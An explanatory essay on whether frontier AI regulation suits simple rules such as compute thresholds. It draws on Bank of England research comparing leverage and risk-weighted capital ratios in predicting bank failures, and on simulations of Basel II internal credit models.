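# Does frontier AI meet the conditions under which simple regulatory rules outperform detailed ones?

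## What makes a simple rule beat a detailed one

After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, researchers at the Bank of England, the British central bank, argued that simple rules work better than detailed ones when data are scarce, when nobody understands the causes well and when the environment shifts. A simple rule, such as one fixed limit or one prohibition, has few or no estimated parameters (numbers that somebody has to fit to past data). A detailed rule makes demands that vary with many measured or modelled features of the regulated firm or system. Most modern regulation leans towards detail, on the reasonable view that a rule which uses more information will fit the facts better. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a speech to central bankers, made the case for simple rules. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021), written together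 with psychologists who study rules of thumb, developed it further. Lawmakers are now writing rules for the most capable AI systems, which at first glance seem to meet all three conditions.

Bank capital rules range from very simple to very detailed. A leverage ratio divides a bank's capital by its total assets and counts every asset equally, so nobody has to estimate how risky each asset is. The first Basel Accord, the 1988 international agreement on bank capital, used five risk weights and ran to 30 pages. Its 2004 successor let banks use their own risk models. Haldane and Madouros guessed that a large bank's loan book then involved thousands of estimated and calibrated parameters, perhaps tens of thousands, with a typical credit model resting on 20 to 30 years of data.

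A rulebook for AI effectively has parameters, even though it would rarely contain a regression. When a requirement varies with some feature of a model, the rule's writers have to judge how much that feature matters, based on the experience available at the time.

### Coverage and requirements

A regulation determines which firms or systems it covers and what they must do. Coverage usually depends on a threshold, a value of some measure above which obligations apply. A law can be simple about one of these and detailed about the other. A statute might cover every AI model above a certain size and then require an elaborate risk assessment for each. Or it might use elaborate tests to find the dangerous models and then impose a single flat prohibition on them.

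A coverage rule can err by missing a dangerous case or catching a harmless one. Its hit rate is the share of dangerous cases it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. The harm a false alarm does depends on what it triggers. If a firm only has to fill in a form, lawmakers can tolerate many false alarms. A requirement can be too strict or too lax, and the error falls on every covered firm or on the public.

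Evidence that a simple rule does one of these jobs well is therefore only weak evidence that it does the other well. Aikman and colleagues studied both, using simulated capital requirements and indicators for spotting fragile banks. They also warned that an indicator that worked well in the past may become less predictive once regulators start to watch it, an example of what economists call Goodhart's law.

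### Frontier AI, training compute and evaluations

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability at the time. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build them by training large neural networks on text, code and images, then training them further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The same system can draft a contract, find a flaw in a program and help plan a laboratory experiment, so a regulator cannot list its uses in advance as it could for an aircraft part. Only a few models from a few companies qualify as frontier AI at any moment, and a system that qualifies this year may be ordinary in two years.

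Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common approximation multiplies the number of adjustable weights in the network by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A network with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of data needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training compute serves as a proxy for risk, which nobody can measure directly. A developer can calculate it before training begins and report it as one number. However, better methods achieve the same ability with fewer calculations, so the same number of FLOP can produce a more capable model in later years.

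An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, such as break into a computer network, or tends to do, such as deceive its users. Developers, government institutes and independent testers all run evaluations. A rule that sets obligations by the results of many evaluations is a detailed rule. It can use far more information than a count of FLOP, but someone has to decide how much weight to give each test, and the only way to check those weights is against data on which models later caused harm and which did not.

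### Risk and uncertainty

The Bank of England argument starts from Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for situations in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records of past experience. Under uncertainty the probabilities are unknown, usually because the situation is "in a high degree unique" and nobody can form such a group. An insurer can pool thousands of house fires, but a regulator estimating the chance of a systemic banking crisis next year has only a handful of crises to look at, and they happened under different laws and with different financial instruments.

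Knight added that the difference is not absolute, because even true uncertainties show some regularity when people group them by almost any common element. The question is then how many past cases resemble the present one closely enough to count. Statisticians call that number n, and much of the case for simple rules depends on how small it is.

Aikman and colleagues argue that when the probabilities are unknown, leaving information out can make a rule more accurate as well as reduce the effort it takes. They accept that when the probabilities are known, ignoring information can save effort but never improve accuracy. Haldane and Madouros make the same point with a weather analogy, in which policy can respond to every raindrop under risk, where the probabilities are known, but may do better to respond only to thunderstorms under uncertainty, where they are not.

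### Bias, variance and thirty temperature readings

How can throwing information away help? The standard answer splits a rule's expected error into parts:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Fitting a rule separately to many samples of the same size from the same world would produce different versions of it. Bias is the error the rule makes on average across these versions because it ignores relevant information. Variance is the error from estimating the parameters from one limited sample, and it shows up as scatter among the versions. Noise is whatever no rule could predict. Simple rules tend to have more bias and detailed ones more variance.

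Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) illustrated this with daily temperatures in London in 2000. They fitted polynomials, curves that can bend more often as their degree rises, to samples of 30 days. Higher-degree curves matched the sampled days more closely, but the error on other days fell only until degree 4 and then rose.

London's true pattern is unknown, so the London data can't be used to measure how much of the error was bias. The two researchers therefore invented a location whose true pattern was a degree-3 polynomial, added noise, and again drew 30 observations. (Later retellings, including that of Aikman and colleagues, describe this curve as London's too.) A degree-2 polynomial cannot match this pattern, so it is biased, while a degree-10 polynomial can match it exactly and has no bias. The degree-2 curve still predicted better, because the degree-10 curve, with eleven parameters and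 30 noisy observations, fit the noise in the sample.

This result is weaker than it may sound, because degree 3 beat both and degree 1 had significant bias. The example shows that a rule can be too crude for its data as well as too detailed.

Real data also support the argument. Gigerenzer and Brighton report a comparison of multiple regression and "tallying" on 20 data sets. Tallying counts the cues for and against, weighting them equally. Regression fitted the known half of the data better, but tallying was better on average at predicting the other half. Earlier work had found that tallying succeeds when the outcome is hard to predict, when there are ten or fewer cases per cue, and when the cues overlap. The corresponding rule in finance is to split money equally among all available assets. Because this rule estimates nothing, it has bias but no variance. Aikman and colleagues cite a study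 of 25 assets in which optimising methods beat the equal split only with more than 3,000 months (250 years) of data.

### The crossover

In a standard regression, we can calculate how much data a detailed rule needs. Suppose we fit a rule with p parameters by least squares to n observations, each with noise of variance σ². The variances of the n fitted values add up to σ²p, because each parameter absorbs one observation's worth of noise. Estimation therefore adds an average squared error of about σ²p/n per observation.

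Now compare a detailed rule with p parameters and a simple one with k. Assume that the detailed rule includes everything relevant, so that it has no bias, while the simple rule leaves out p − k of its parameters and pays for that with some bias. Leaving aside the noise, which is the same for both, the errors are:

- detailed rule: σ²p/n
- simple rule: bias² + σ²k/n

The detailed rule wins when the first quantity is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

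n > σ²(p − k) / bias²

Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, gives an equivalent condition for regression models that omit predictors. It implies her list of circumstances that favour the smaller model: very noisy data, small true effects of the omitted predictors, highly correlated predictors, and small samples.

For example, if σ² = 1, p = 20, k = 1 and bias² = 0.05, the detailed rule needs more than 1 × 19 / 0.05 = 380 observations to outperform the simple one.

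| Observations | Added error, detailed rule | Added error, simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.400 | 0.070 |
| 100 | 0.200 | 0.060 |
| 380 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.051 |

Wrongly choosing the simple rule does less harm than wrongly choosing the detailed one. A regulator who picks the simple rule when data are plentiful loses at most 0.05, however large the sample grows, while one who picks the detailed rule with 50 observations loses 0.33. But this advantage depends on the bias being small, which is hard to check when data are scarce.

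The approximation also understates the detailed rule's error. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) shows that the guaranteed error of least squares is at least σ²p/(n − p + 1) whatever the distribution of the predictors, and that it equals σ²p/(n − p − 1) when they follow a bell curve centred on zero. The difference is small with hundreds of observations. In the bell-curve case, the crossover in the example moves from 380 observations to about 400. With 30 observations and 20 parameters, the approximation gives an added error of 0.67, while the exact bell-curve formula gives 2.2.

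A more serious problem is the assumption that the detailed rule has no bias. Its makers may have measured the wrong features or combined them in the wrong way. The denominator then becomes the difference between the two squared biases. If the detailed rule in the example has a squared bias of 0.03, the gap shrinks to 0.02 and the crossover rises to about 950 observations. If its bias is as large as the simple rule's, no amount of data will make it outperform the simple rule. So it matters whether anyone understands the causes of the harm, however much data there is.

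There are also good arguments for detailed rules. Some alternatives to plain least squares pull uncertain estimates towards zero, which lets a rule use many features with a smaller increase in variance. A regulator can also put a simple floor under a detailed model, as Aikman and colleagues did with some success in their simulations. And where data are abundant, a detailed rule can outperform a simple one. In 2006, Netflix released a huge set of film ratings and offered a million dollars for better predictions. The winners, as Shmueli recounts, combined many different models, although adding facts about actors and directors did not improve the predictions. The formula treats detail as a matter of degree, and the best rule for a given problem may well be somewhere between the simplest and the most detailed.

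### When old data stop counting

The n in the formula counts only observations from the process the rule currently applies to. A regime shift is a change in the process that produces outcomes, and it makes older data misleading. Suppose a regulator holds 1,000 observations, which is above the crossover of 380 where the detailed rule starts to do better, but a regime shift occurred after the 800th. Only 200 observations are usable. At that sample size, the detailed rule has an added error of 0.10 and the simple rule 0.055, so the simple rule now does better.

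The regulator could keep all 1,000 observations, which would reduce the detailed rule's variance to about 0.02. But its estimates would then describe a mix of old and new conditions, weighted four-fifths toward the old. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much changed, which can be estimated only roughly from 200 observations.

Repeated shifts limit the sample size, n. If 50 useful observations arrive each year and a regime lasts three years, the usable sample never exceeds 150. A detailed rule that needs 380 observations to match a simple one will therefore never do so, however long the regulator waits.

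Fat tails, where extreme losses are much more common than a bell curve implies, also favor simple rules. They raise the variance of the noise, σ², and the crossover rises in proportion to it. If the variance is four times as large, the example needs 1,520 observations. With very fat tails even that figure is too low, because most samples contain no extreme event and the few that do are dominated by it. Mourtada notes that least squares may perform poorly when the noise is heavy-tailed, and that other estimators may then be necessary.

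When a harm has hardly happened yet, regulators cannot put real values for σ² and bias² into the formula. They can still use it to identify which facts about a field favour simpler rules and which favour more detailed ones.

### Six conditions

Six such facts can be checked against cases:

1. Few relevant observations: past cases that resemble the present one are scarce compared with the number of parameters a detailed rule would need.
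2. Poorly understood causes: nobody can say with confidence which features produce the harm, so a detailed rule has a bias of its own.
3. Regime shifts: the process changes faster than usable data build up.
4. Fat-tailed losses: a few extreme events account for much of the harm, and ordinary samples seldom include them.
5. A stable link between the crude measure and the harm: the proxy goes on tracking the danger it stands for, which keeps the simple rule's bias small.
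6. Limited scope for gaming: firms cannot cheaply change the measure while leaving the danger as it was.

The argument is usually stated using only the first three conditions. These count against the detailed rule, as do fat tails, which Aikman and colleagues stress based on their simulations. But a field can meet all four conditions and still have no simple rule worth adopting if every available crude measure is bad. The last two conditions are what a simple rule itself needs. They can also conflict with the others, because a regime shift that makes a detailed model obsolete may also break the link between a crude proxy and the harm.

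Gaming is the hardest of the six to judge, because firms game detailed rules too. Aikman and colleagues argue that banks will try to get round any rule when enough money is at stake, and that supervisors may find this easier to spot when the rule is simple. The question is therefore whether the simple rule is easier to game than the detailed one it would replace. A leverage ratio on its own may encourage banks to hold riskier assets, since it counts all assets the same. To guard against this, Haldane and Madouros proposed putting it on a more equal footing with the risk-weighted capital ratio, which divides capital by assets weighted by their estimated riskiness.

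## Leverage and risk-weighted capital in the bank failures of 2007 to 2009

Most large banks had published the figures for both a simple leverage ratio and a more detailed risk-weighted capital ratio at the end of 2006. Within three years, dozens of them had failed or needed rescue in the financial crisis, so researchers could test which ratio had better predicted which banks would get into trouble.

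### From five risk weights to internal models

Both ratios usually use Tier 1 capital as the numerator, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses first. Suppose two banks each have $100 billion of assets and $4 billion of capital, so both have a leverage ratio of 4%. If the average risk weight is 20% for the first bank's assets and 80% for the second's, their risk-weighted ratios are 20% and 5%. That gap reflects a real difference in risk only to the extent that the weights are accurate.

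Under Basel I, a bank could calculate its capital requirement by hand. The five risk weights ranged from zero to 100% and applied to broad classes of asset, and the rule served as a backstop to the bank's own judgement of risk. Banks learned to exploit the coarse weights. In 1996 an amendment let them use internal models for market risk, the risk of losses on assets they trade. Basel II extended this to credit risk in 2004, and its designers intended the models to produce lower capital charges, as a reward for better risk management. Basel I was 30 pages long, Basel II was 347, and the Basel III documents of 2010 totalled 616.

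Haldane and Madouros estimated how many parameters a large bank needed to model its loan book. Mortgages alone took about 40 models with 400 to 600 estimated parameters, and wholesale lending took about 100 models with 500 to 1,500. The trading book probably needed many more. A large firm's model of trading losses may track several thousand risk factors and must include how each one moves with every other. With 3,000 factors, there are about 4.5 million variances and covariances to estimate. Such models often had less than five years of data, and even five years of daily returns on 3,000 factors would provide only about 3.8 million numbers, fewer than the parameters to be estimated.

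### The largest banks

Haldane and Madouros's main test covered about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. They counted a bank as failed if it went into resolution (an official winding-up or restructuring) or required government intervention, which gave 37 failures. The failed banks entered the crisis with leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors', a difference significant at the 1% level. The two groups' risk-weighted capital ratios did not differ significantly.

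A logit regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, gave the same result. Each extra percentage point on the leverage ratio was associated with about 30% lower odds of failure (a coefficient of −0.37, with a standard error of 0.13). The coefficient on the risk-weighted ratio was −0.16, with a standard error of 0.11, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. It shrank to −0.07 when the regression included both ratios. The leverage ratio remained statistically significant when the researchers controlled for each country's growth, current account and credit.

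Aikman and colleagues extended the comparison to eleven indicators and 116 banks in 25 countries, including 42 banks that failed. For each indicator, they looked for the cut-off with the largest gap between the share of failed banks it flagged and the share of surviving banks it flagged. The best cut-off for the leverage ratio was 4.15%, which flagged 74% of the banks that failed and 35% of those that survived, a gap of about 40 points. The largest gap for the risk-weighted ratio was about 22 points. The simpler measure of funding also had a larger gap than the more complex one. The gap was 34 points for the ratio of loans to deposits and 14 points for the net stable funding ratio, which weights assets and liabilities by how easily the bank could sell or lose them.

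This comparison of leverage and risk-weighted capital ratios is weaker evidence against detailed rules than it looks. Haldane and Madouros chose very large banks partly because such banks were likely to use complex internal models. But as Aikman and colleagues point out, the banks calculated their 2005 and 2006 ratios on a Basel I basis, with only a few categories of risk. The comparison was therefore between a leverage ratio, which gives every asset the same weight, and a risk-weighted ratio with about five weights. It did not test Basel II's credit models, which have thousands of parameters, and the Bank of England team had to use simulated capital charges to assess them.

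Very few of these banks technically defaulted, because governments stepped in, so counting the failures also meant judging how much support amounted to failure. Aikman and colleagues mostly followed an existing classification but changed it for a few banks, counting UniCredit as a survivor and Nordea as a failure. All 42 failures came from a single crisis, so although they provide many observations of how banks fared in that crisis, they arguably amount to only one observation of banking crises in general.

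### Smaller American banks

Haldane and Madouros repeated the exercise on about 8,500 US banks with federal deposit insurance, most of them small and regional. They counted a bank as failed if it had entered receivership, as 442 had since 2007. The ranking reversed, with the risk-weighted ratio significant at the 1% level and the leverage ratio not significant even at 10%.

When both ratios were in the same regression, the leverage ratio became highly significant but with the wrong sign, meaning that banks with more capital per dollar of assets were more likely to fail. A bank's leverage ratio divided by its risk-weighted ratio is its average risk weight, so among banks with the same risk-weighted ratio, those with higher leverage ratios have higher average risk weights. The regression therefore implies that banks with riskier assets, as Basel I classified them, failed more often, and that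 the weights, though crude, contained real information about these banks.

Haldane and Madouros offer two possible explanations. One is that banks gamed the leverage ratio. US banks already faced a minimum ratio, which may have encouraged them to seek riskier assets, and risk weights would tend to reflect that added risk. The other is that small banks are simpler, so their risk is easier to calibrate and a risk-based rule works better.

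To help choose between these, they tested whether a detailed model would beat a simple one even among small banks. The detailed model used five indicators that supervisors commonly rely on, covering capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. They fitted it to random samples of banks and used it to predict failures among about 4,300 others, repeating this 10,000 times for each sample size. With samples of 100 banks, the detailed model did worse than every model that used only one of the indicators, and worse than a constant that gave every bank the same chance of failure. With 1,000 banks, it beat the constant but still lost to a model that used only liquidity.

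The cause is the variance problem from the bias and variance formula. It is worse than it looks from the sample sizes, because when events are rare, the number of failures limits a model more than the number of firms does. About 5% of these banks failed, so a sample of 100 contains about five failures from which to estimate five weights, and a sample of 1,000 contains about fifty.

It is less clear that the test helps to explain the reversal. The five-indicator model did badly because its weights had to be estimated from the sample, whereas the Basel weights were fixed in advance. Fixed weights could work well for small banks even though a newly fitted model does not.

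A regulator who had to commit to a single indicator in advance could also easily have picked the wrong one. At 100 banks any of the five would have done, but at 1,000 the liquidity measure stands out only in hindsight. Durand, Le Quang and Vialfont (2023), in *Are Basel III requirements up to the task*, fitted several machine-learning models to US bank failures and balance sheets from 2000 to 2018 and found that capital predicted default better than liquidity did.

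### A few measures together

A simple rule can use more than one measure. Aikman and colleagues built what they call a fast-and-frugal tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, any of which can settle the matter:

1. Is the leverage ratio below 4.1%? If so, red flag.
2. Is the bank's stock-market value below 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets? If so, red flag.
3. Is its wholesale funding (money from financial institutions and markets, which can leave quickly) below $177 billion? If so, green flag.
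4. Are its loans more than 1.4 times its retail deposits? If so, red flag; otherwise green.

The Swiss bank UBS had a leverage ratio of 1.7% at the end of 2006, so the tree immediately gives it a red flag. A regression would have weighed its thin capital against its other figures, which looked healthy. The American bank Wachovia had a leverage ratio of 5.6% and got a green flag. It later failed, partly because of its large holdings of subprime mortgages, and none of the tree's four questions covers the kinds of loans a bank holds.

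The tree flagged 82% of the failures and 50% of the survivors among the banks used to build it. The leverage ratio alone flagged 74% and 35%, which is slightly better by the measure the researchers used to rank single indicators. The tree does better only if missing a given share of the failures matters roughly twice as much as wrongly flagging the same share of the survivors. That weighting seems reasonable for a regulator of very large banks.

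The researchers compared trees with logistic regression using the same indicators. They fitted both to a random 70% of the banks, tested them on the other 30% and repeated this 1,000 times. With four indicators, the regression beat the trees built by an algorithm, but not the one the researchers had designed by hand. Without the wholesale funding indicator, the algorithm's trees tended to beat the regression. Overall, the simpler method performed about as well as the regression, and its clearest advantage was that a supervisor could explain it to a bank's board.

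Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021), in *The more the merrier*, looked at three measures from Basel III: the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted capital ratio and the net stable funding ratio. Their rule flags a bank that falls below the threshold on any one of them. Using data on 76 large banks from 2006, they searched for the thresholds that reached each hit rate with the fewest false alarms. At hit rates below 80%, leverage alone did as well as all three together. At higher hit rates the three together did best. These were the thresholds for catching 85% of the failures:

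| | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted ratio | Net stable funding ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 4.15% | 5.52% | 76% |
| Each on its own | 5.00% | 9.04% | 109% |

Each threshold can be lower when the three ratios are combined, because a bank fails the test if it falls below any one of them. The threshold drops much more for the risk-weighted ratio than for the leverage ratio. In the sample that Aikman and colleagues used, the median risk-weighted ratio was 7.89% among failed banks and 8.34% among survivors, so a threshold of 5.52% would catch only unusual cases. The leverage ratio probably identifies most of the failures that the combined rule catches, and the other two ratios add a few that leverage misses.

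If failures were as common among the 76 banks as in the larger sample, about 28 failed, and the difference between hit rates of 80% and 85% is one or two banks. Buckmann and colleagues found broadly the same results with data from 2005 and also ran out-of-sample tests. But all three Bank of England studies drew on the same population of large banks in the same crisis, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

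The combined rule is also only partly simple. It has three thresholds and no fitted weights, but two of its three ratios depend on weights that somebody had to set. It shows that a few simple thresholds can make good use of detailed inputs, but not that regulators should discard the detail.

### The arithmetic of insolvency

Leverage has an advantage as a predictor that has little to do with simplicity. A bank's assets equal its debts plus its equity. When assets lose value, as Hogan, Meredith and Pan note in *Evaluating Risk-Based Capital Regulation*, the loss reduces equity and leaves the debts unchanged. If a bank has $100 billion of assets, $96 billion of debts and $4 billion of equity, a 5% fall leaves it with $95 billion of assets against $96 billion of debts, and it is insolvent. In general:

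insolvent if (loss as a share of assets) > (equity as a share of assets)

The right-hand side is the leverage ratio. The regulatory version, which uses Tier 1 capital as the numerator, is a close approximation. Nobody has to estimate this relationship from past crises, and it will hold in the next one whatever the cause.

The size of the loss in this identity depends on how risky the bank's assets are, which risk weights are meant to measure. If two banks face a similar range of losses, the one with the lower leverage ratio is more likely to fail. If one holds government bonds and the other subprime mortgages, ranking them by leverage ratio may give the wrong order, as it did for Wachovia. The leverage ratio therefore works best when banks' assets are similarly risky, or when nobody can tell whose are riskier.

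The identity also helps in years when hardly any banks fail. *Forecasting bank leverage* (2016) proposes forecasting the leverage ratio because statisticians cannot fit a model of bank failure in such years. Every bank has a leverage ratio every quarter, so data are still plentiful. This works because people already know how the ratio relates to failure.

A bank with a 4% leverage ratio can lose about 4% of its assets before its capital is gone. No similar calculation converts 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute into an amount of damage. A compute threshold may still be a good rule, but the success of the leverage ratio is little evidence for it. The case has to rest on evidence about what models trained with a given amount of compute can do.

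### Goodhart's law and other explanations

Before the crisis, most countries regulated the risk-weighted ratio but not leverage. Buckmann and colleagues found that the risk-weighted ratio was the worst of their three predictors of bank failure and the leverage ratio was the best. They suggest Goodhart's law as a possible reason, since banks may have made transactions that increased their leverage but that the risk weights did not count as risky. If so, the leverage ratio may have predicted well partly because banks in most countries were not yet trying to meet it.

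North American regulators already limited leverage, which allows a check on whether regulating a ratio makes it a worse predictor. When Buckmann and colleagues split their sample, the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor in North America, and leverage was better in the rest of the world, where regulators had mostly not limited it. Aikman and colleagues had also found that leverage did relatively less well among the US banks in their sample. But North American regulators limited both ratios, so Goodhart's law alone does not explain why the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor there. In both places, a combination of the two ratios did better than either alone.

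The pattern fits Goodhart's law, but Buckmann and colleagues caution that the risks themselves may have differed between regions. *Predicting bank failures* (Yang, 2016) provides evidence that regulation does not fully explain the pattern. Yang studied 417 failures of US commercial banks between 2008 and 2012, all under the same leverage rule. The leverage ratio predicted failure better among the largest tenth of banks, while the risk-weighted ratio did better among the rest. In each group, adding the other ratio did not improve the prediction. If regulating leverage had destroyed its value as a signal, it should have done so for the larger banks too. Yang's result fits better with the idea that risk weights work where banks are simple.

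Yang's study does not settle the matter, because hardly any of the hundred largest US banks failed. The government rescued many of them, and her model treats rescued banks as survivors. Her "large" banks are therefore mostly not the very large banks in the Bank of England samples.

Yang's data also suggest that timing explains part of the reversal. Failing banks' leverage ratios fell below those of other banks only ten to twelve quarters before failure, while their risk-weighted ratios had been lower for much longer. Haldane and Madouros measured both ratios at the end of 2006. Many US banks were still failing in 2010, at least thirteen quarters later, and leverage would have given little warning that far ahead. When Yang measured the ratios one year before failure, both were highly significant across all banks.

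Detailed rules also attract gaming. Yang cites Mariathasan and Merrouche, who found that banks reported their assets as less risky once they could use internal models. The decline in reported risk was larger among weakly capitalised banks, which had the most to gain from models that made their assets look safe.

A regulated measure can also predict failure poorly because the regulation is working. If supervisors made every risky bank hold just enough extra capital to bring its chance of failure down to that of other banks, capital ratios would not predict which banks failed, even though the rule had worked. A minimum requirement also raises weak banks' ratios towards those of other banks, which leaves less variation for a test to use. The weak predictive performance of the risk-weighted ratio is therefore compatible with gaming, bad weights and partial success, and comparing failed and surviving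 banks can't easily separate these explanations.

### Predicting failure and preventing it

The sharpest objection to Haldane's speech is that the leverage ratio, though the better predictor, would work badly as the main requirement. A VoxEU column compares a flat leverage ratio to a rule that every seawall in the world should have the same height, which would be too low on some coasts and wastefully high on others. A bank could also get round the ratio simply by moving its lending towards more speculative projects, since it would not have to raise more capital. The column recommends keeping risk weights, setting much higher capital charges overall and using the leverage ratio only to monitor banks.

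This is a good argument against relying on leverage alone. It is weaker against using a leverage ratio alongside a risk-weighted one, as Haldane and Madouros proposed, because the risk-weighted requirement would limit speculative lending while the leverage ratio would limit holdings of assets that a bank's models rate as safe. The column is also right that the general level of capital mattered a great deal. Before the crisis, according to the column, some banks had core capital of as little as 2% of risk-adjusted assets, which would have left them exposed under almost any formula.

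Even if banks don't game the rule, the best threshold for spotting weak banks is not necessarily the right minimum to impose on them. Haldane and Madouros found that a leverage ratio of around 4% best separated failures from survivors. They estimated that the world's largest banks would have needed more than 7% to guard against failure in this crisis. Basel III set the minimum at 3%. A prediction test can produce the 4% figure, which balances missed failures against false alarms, but not the 7% figure, which depends on how large the losses were.

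The tests also do not show what effect extra capital would have had. Banks with low leverage ratios may have had managers who liked risk and would have found other ways to take it if regulators had made them raise more capital. The accounting identity gives some reason for optimism, because more equity absorbs more loss whoever is in charge, provided the assets stay the same. But data from banks that faced no leverage limit cannot show whether the assets would have stayed the same.

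Regulators also face pressure to refine a simple limit once it is in force. In 2025 Money and Banking, an economics blog, criticised a US proposal to tie the leverage requirement for each of the largest banks to a surcharge based on that bank's risk. The blog argued that the leverage ratio is valuable because it does not rely on risk assessments, so mistakes by banks and supervisors affect it less. Under the proposal, a mistake in assessing a bank's risk could weaken both the surcharge and the leverage requirement.

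## Fixed and modelled capital charges for loans and derivatives

Aikman and colleagues could not use the bank failures of 2007 to 2009 to test Basel II's internal models, so they tested the models by simulation. They compared a bank that uses a model to set its capital with banks that apply fixed charges, and counted the years in which losses exceeded capital.

### The simulated loan book

The rating agency Moody's has annual default rates for corporate bonds in each rating grade going back to 1920. Up to 2011, they show long quiet periods and occasional clusters of defaults. The researchers cut this record into overlapping ten-year blocks, drew blocks at random and joined them into 100 artificial histories of 100,000 years each. Drawing whole blocks keeps bad years next to each other and preserves the tendency of default rates in different grades to rise at the same time.

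The simulated bank's corporate loans had roughly the mix of ratings that four large British banks reported in 2012. The researchers set its capital in three ways:

- Basel I requires £8 for every £100 lent to a company, whoever the company is.
- Basel II's standardised approach requires £1.60, £4, £8 or £12, depending on the company's credit rating.
- Basel II's internal ratings-based approach uses a formula, into which the bank puts its own estimate of how likely borrowers in each grade are to default within a year.

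The formula takes this estimated probability of default, PD, and works out the default rate in a year so bad that it should come only once in a thousand:

bad-year default rate = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)]

N is the cumulative normal distribution, G is its inverse, and R is the assumed correlation between borrowers, which falls from 24% towards 12% as PD rises. A PD of 1% gives a bad-year default rate of about 14%. The formula then multiplies that rate by the share of the loan the bank loses in a default, and adjusts for the loan's maturity.

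The simulated bank estimated the probability of default as the average default rate over the previous five years, the shortest period the Basel Committee allowed. This "detailed" rule therefore had only one parameter to estimate per grade, far fewer than a real bank's models, but just five observations from which to estimate it.

With this five-year memory, the bank's losses exceeded its capital in about 1% of years, ten times the 0.1% that the formula is meant to deliver. Neither fixed rule ever failed for the portfolio as a whole. They were more expensive, however, as the bank with the model needed only about two-thirds as much capital on average. The table shows the share of years in which losses exceeded capital:

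| Loans | Model, five-year memory | Basel I | Basel II standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2.4% | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.4% | 0 | 0 |
| BBB | 1.7% | 0 | 0 |
| BB | 3.1% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0 |
| CCC-C | 6.4% | 30% | 18.7% |
| Whole portfolio | 1% | 0 | 0 |

The model failed so often on AA loans, which are very safe, because five years can easily pass without any AA company defaulting, and the estimated PD is then zero. Basel II sets a minimum PD of 0.03%, but the researchers had removed it to see how the model performed on its own. Without that minimum, the bank held almost no capital against these loans after a period without defaults, and the losses from a few defaults were enough to exceed it.

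### How calm years erode a modelled charge

Suppose that 8% of the borrowers in some grade default in one year out of every ten, and 0.1% default in each of the other nine. The loans have an average maturity of two and a half years. The bank loses 45% of a loan when the borrower defaults, so it loses £3.60 per £100 lent in the bad year.

For five years after a bad year, the bank's five-year average default rate is 1.68%, and the formula requires about £9.50 to cover expected and unexpected losses. In the sixth year, the bad year drops out of the average, which falls to 0.1%, and the requirement falls to about £2.40. The requirement is still at that level when the next bad year costs the bank £3.60.

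Over the decade, this bank holds almost £6 of capital on average. A constant charge of £6 would have covered every loss with about the same average capital, so the model requires enough capital overall but in the wrong years.

The fixed rules did better in the simulation even when they required the same average capital as the model. Aikman and colleagues tested this by rescaling the standardised charges so that each grade's charge matched the model's average over the whole simulation. For B-rated loans, even the original Basel I charge failed less often than the model while requiring only two-thirds as much capital.

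The rescaled charges had one unrealistic advantage because they came from averages over the full simulated history, which is longer than any regulator's record. A fixed charge does not depend on recent data, but somebody has to choose its level, and a well-chosen level contains a lot of information about the past. The simulation is therefore partly comparing charges based on a long record with charges based on a short one.

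The researchers simulated an artificial process, varying the fatness of its tails while holding its mean and variance constant. The models tended to do worse as the tails got fatter, probably because a five-year window usually misses the extreme years. The pattern is less clear in the results by grade. A-rated loans had the fattest tails but the lowest failure rate under the model, so other features of a grade, such as how often its borrowers default, must matter too.

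The model fails much less often with a longer memory. In the made-up example, a 20-year window always contains two bad years, so the requirement stays at about £7.50 and the bank never runs short. In the simulation, about 20 years of data brought the failure rate for an average corporate portfolio down to the intended 0.1%. The researchers also plotted one illustrative century of losses on B-rated loans. The model failed five times with a five-year memory and once with a 20-year memory, Basel I failed twice, and the standardised approach never failed.

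But the simulation favours models that use long data histories, because it draws every simulated decade from the same 92 years and so includes no lasting regime shifts. Using 20 years of data fixes the model's problems only if the underlying process stays roughly the same over those 20 years.

### The riskiest loans

The fixed charges were far too low for CCC-C loans, the lowest grade. Losses exceeded capital in 30% of years under Basel I and 18.7% under the standardised approach, compared with 6.4% under the model. The total shortfall was more than four times as large under Basel I as under the model. The model performed better because it required two to three times as much capital.

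The standardised approach applies the same £12 charge to B and CCC-C loans. That charge never failed for B loans but was far too low for CCC-C loans. The model could distinguish the two because companies in the lowest grade default so often that even five years of data contain many defaults. For CCC-C loans, the fixed charge therefore had a large bias, while the model had enough data to keep its variance low.

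CCC-C loans hardly affect the portfolio result, because loans rated AA to B made up about 98% of the big British banks' corporate lending. That share might fall under a flat charge, which gives banks a reason to move into riskier loans. Aikman and colleagues left this shift out of the simulation, along with banks' attempts to tune their models to lower their capital requirements. If enough banks moved into CCC-C loans, the flat charge could start to fail for whole portfolios.

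### A floor under the model

A regulator can keep the model but set a floor on its output. Restoring the official minimum PD of 0.03% materially improved the model's performance on loans rated BB and above. A second test used a higher floor for the riskier grades, equal to half of each grade's historical default rate. With this floor, the model never failed on loans rated AA to B and generally required less capital than the standardised approach. On CCC-C loans, the number and size of failures fell by about a third.

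A floor works well here because the model's dangerous errors all involve requiring too little capital after calm periods. The floor corrects these errors without changing the requirement in other years. In the made-up example, a floor of 0.445%, half the long-run default rate of 0.89%, keeps the requirement from falling below about £5.50, well above the £3.60 that a bad year costs.

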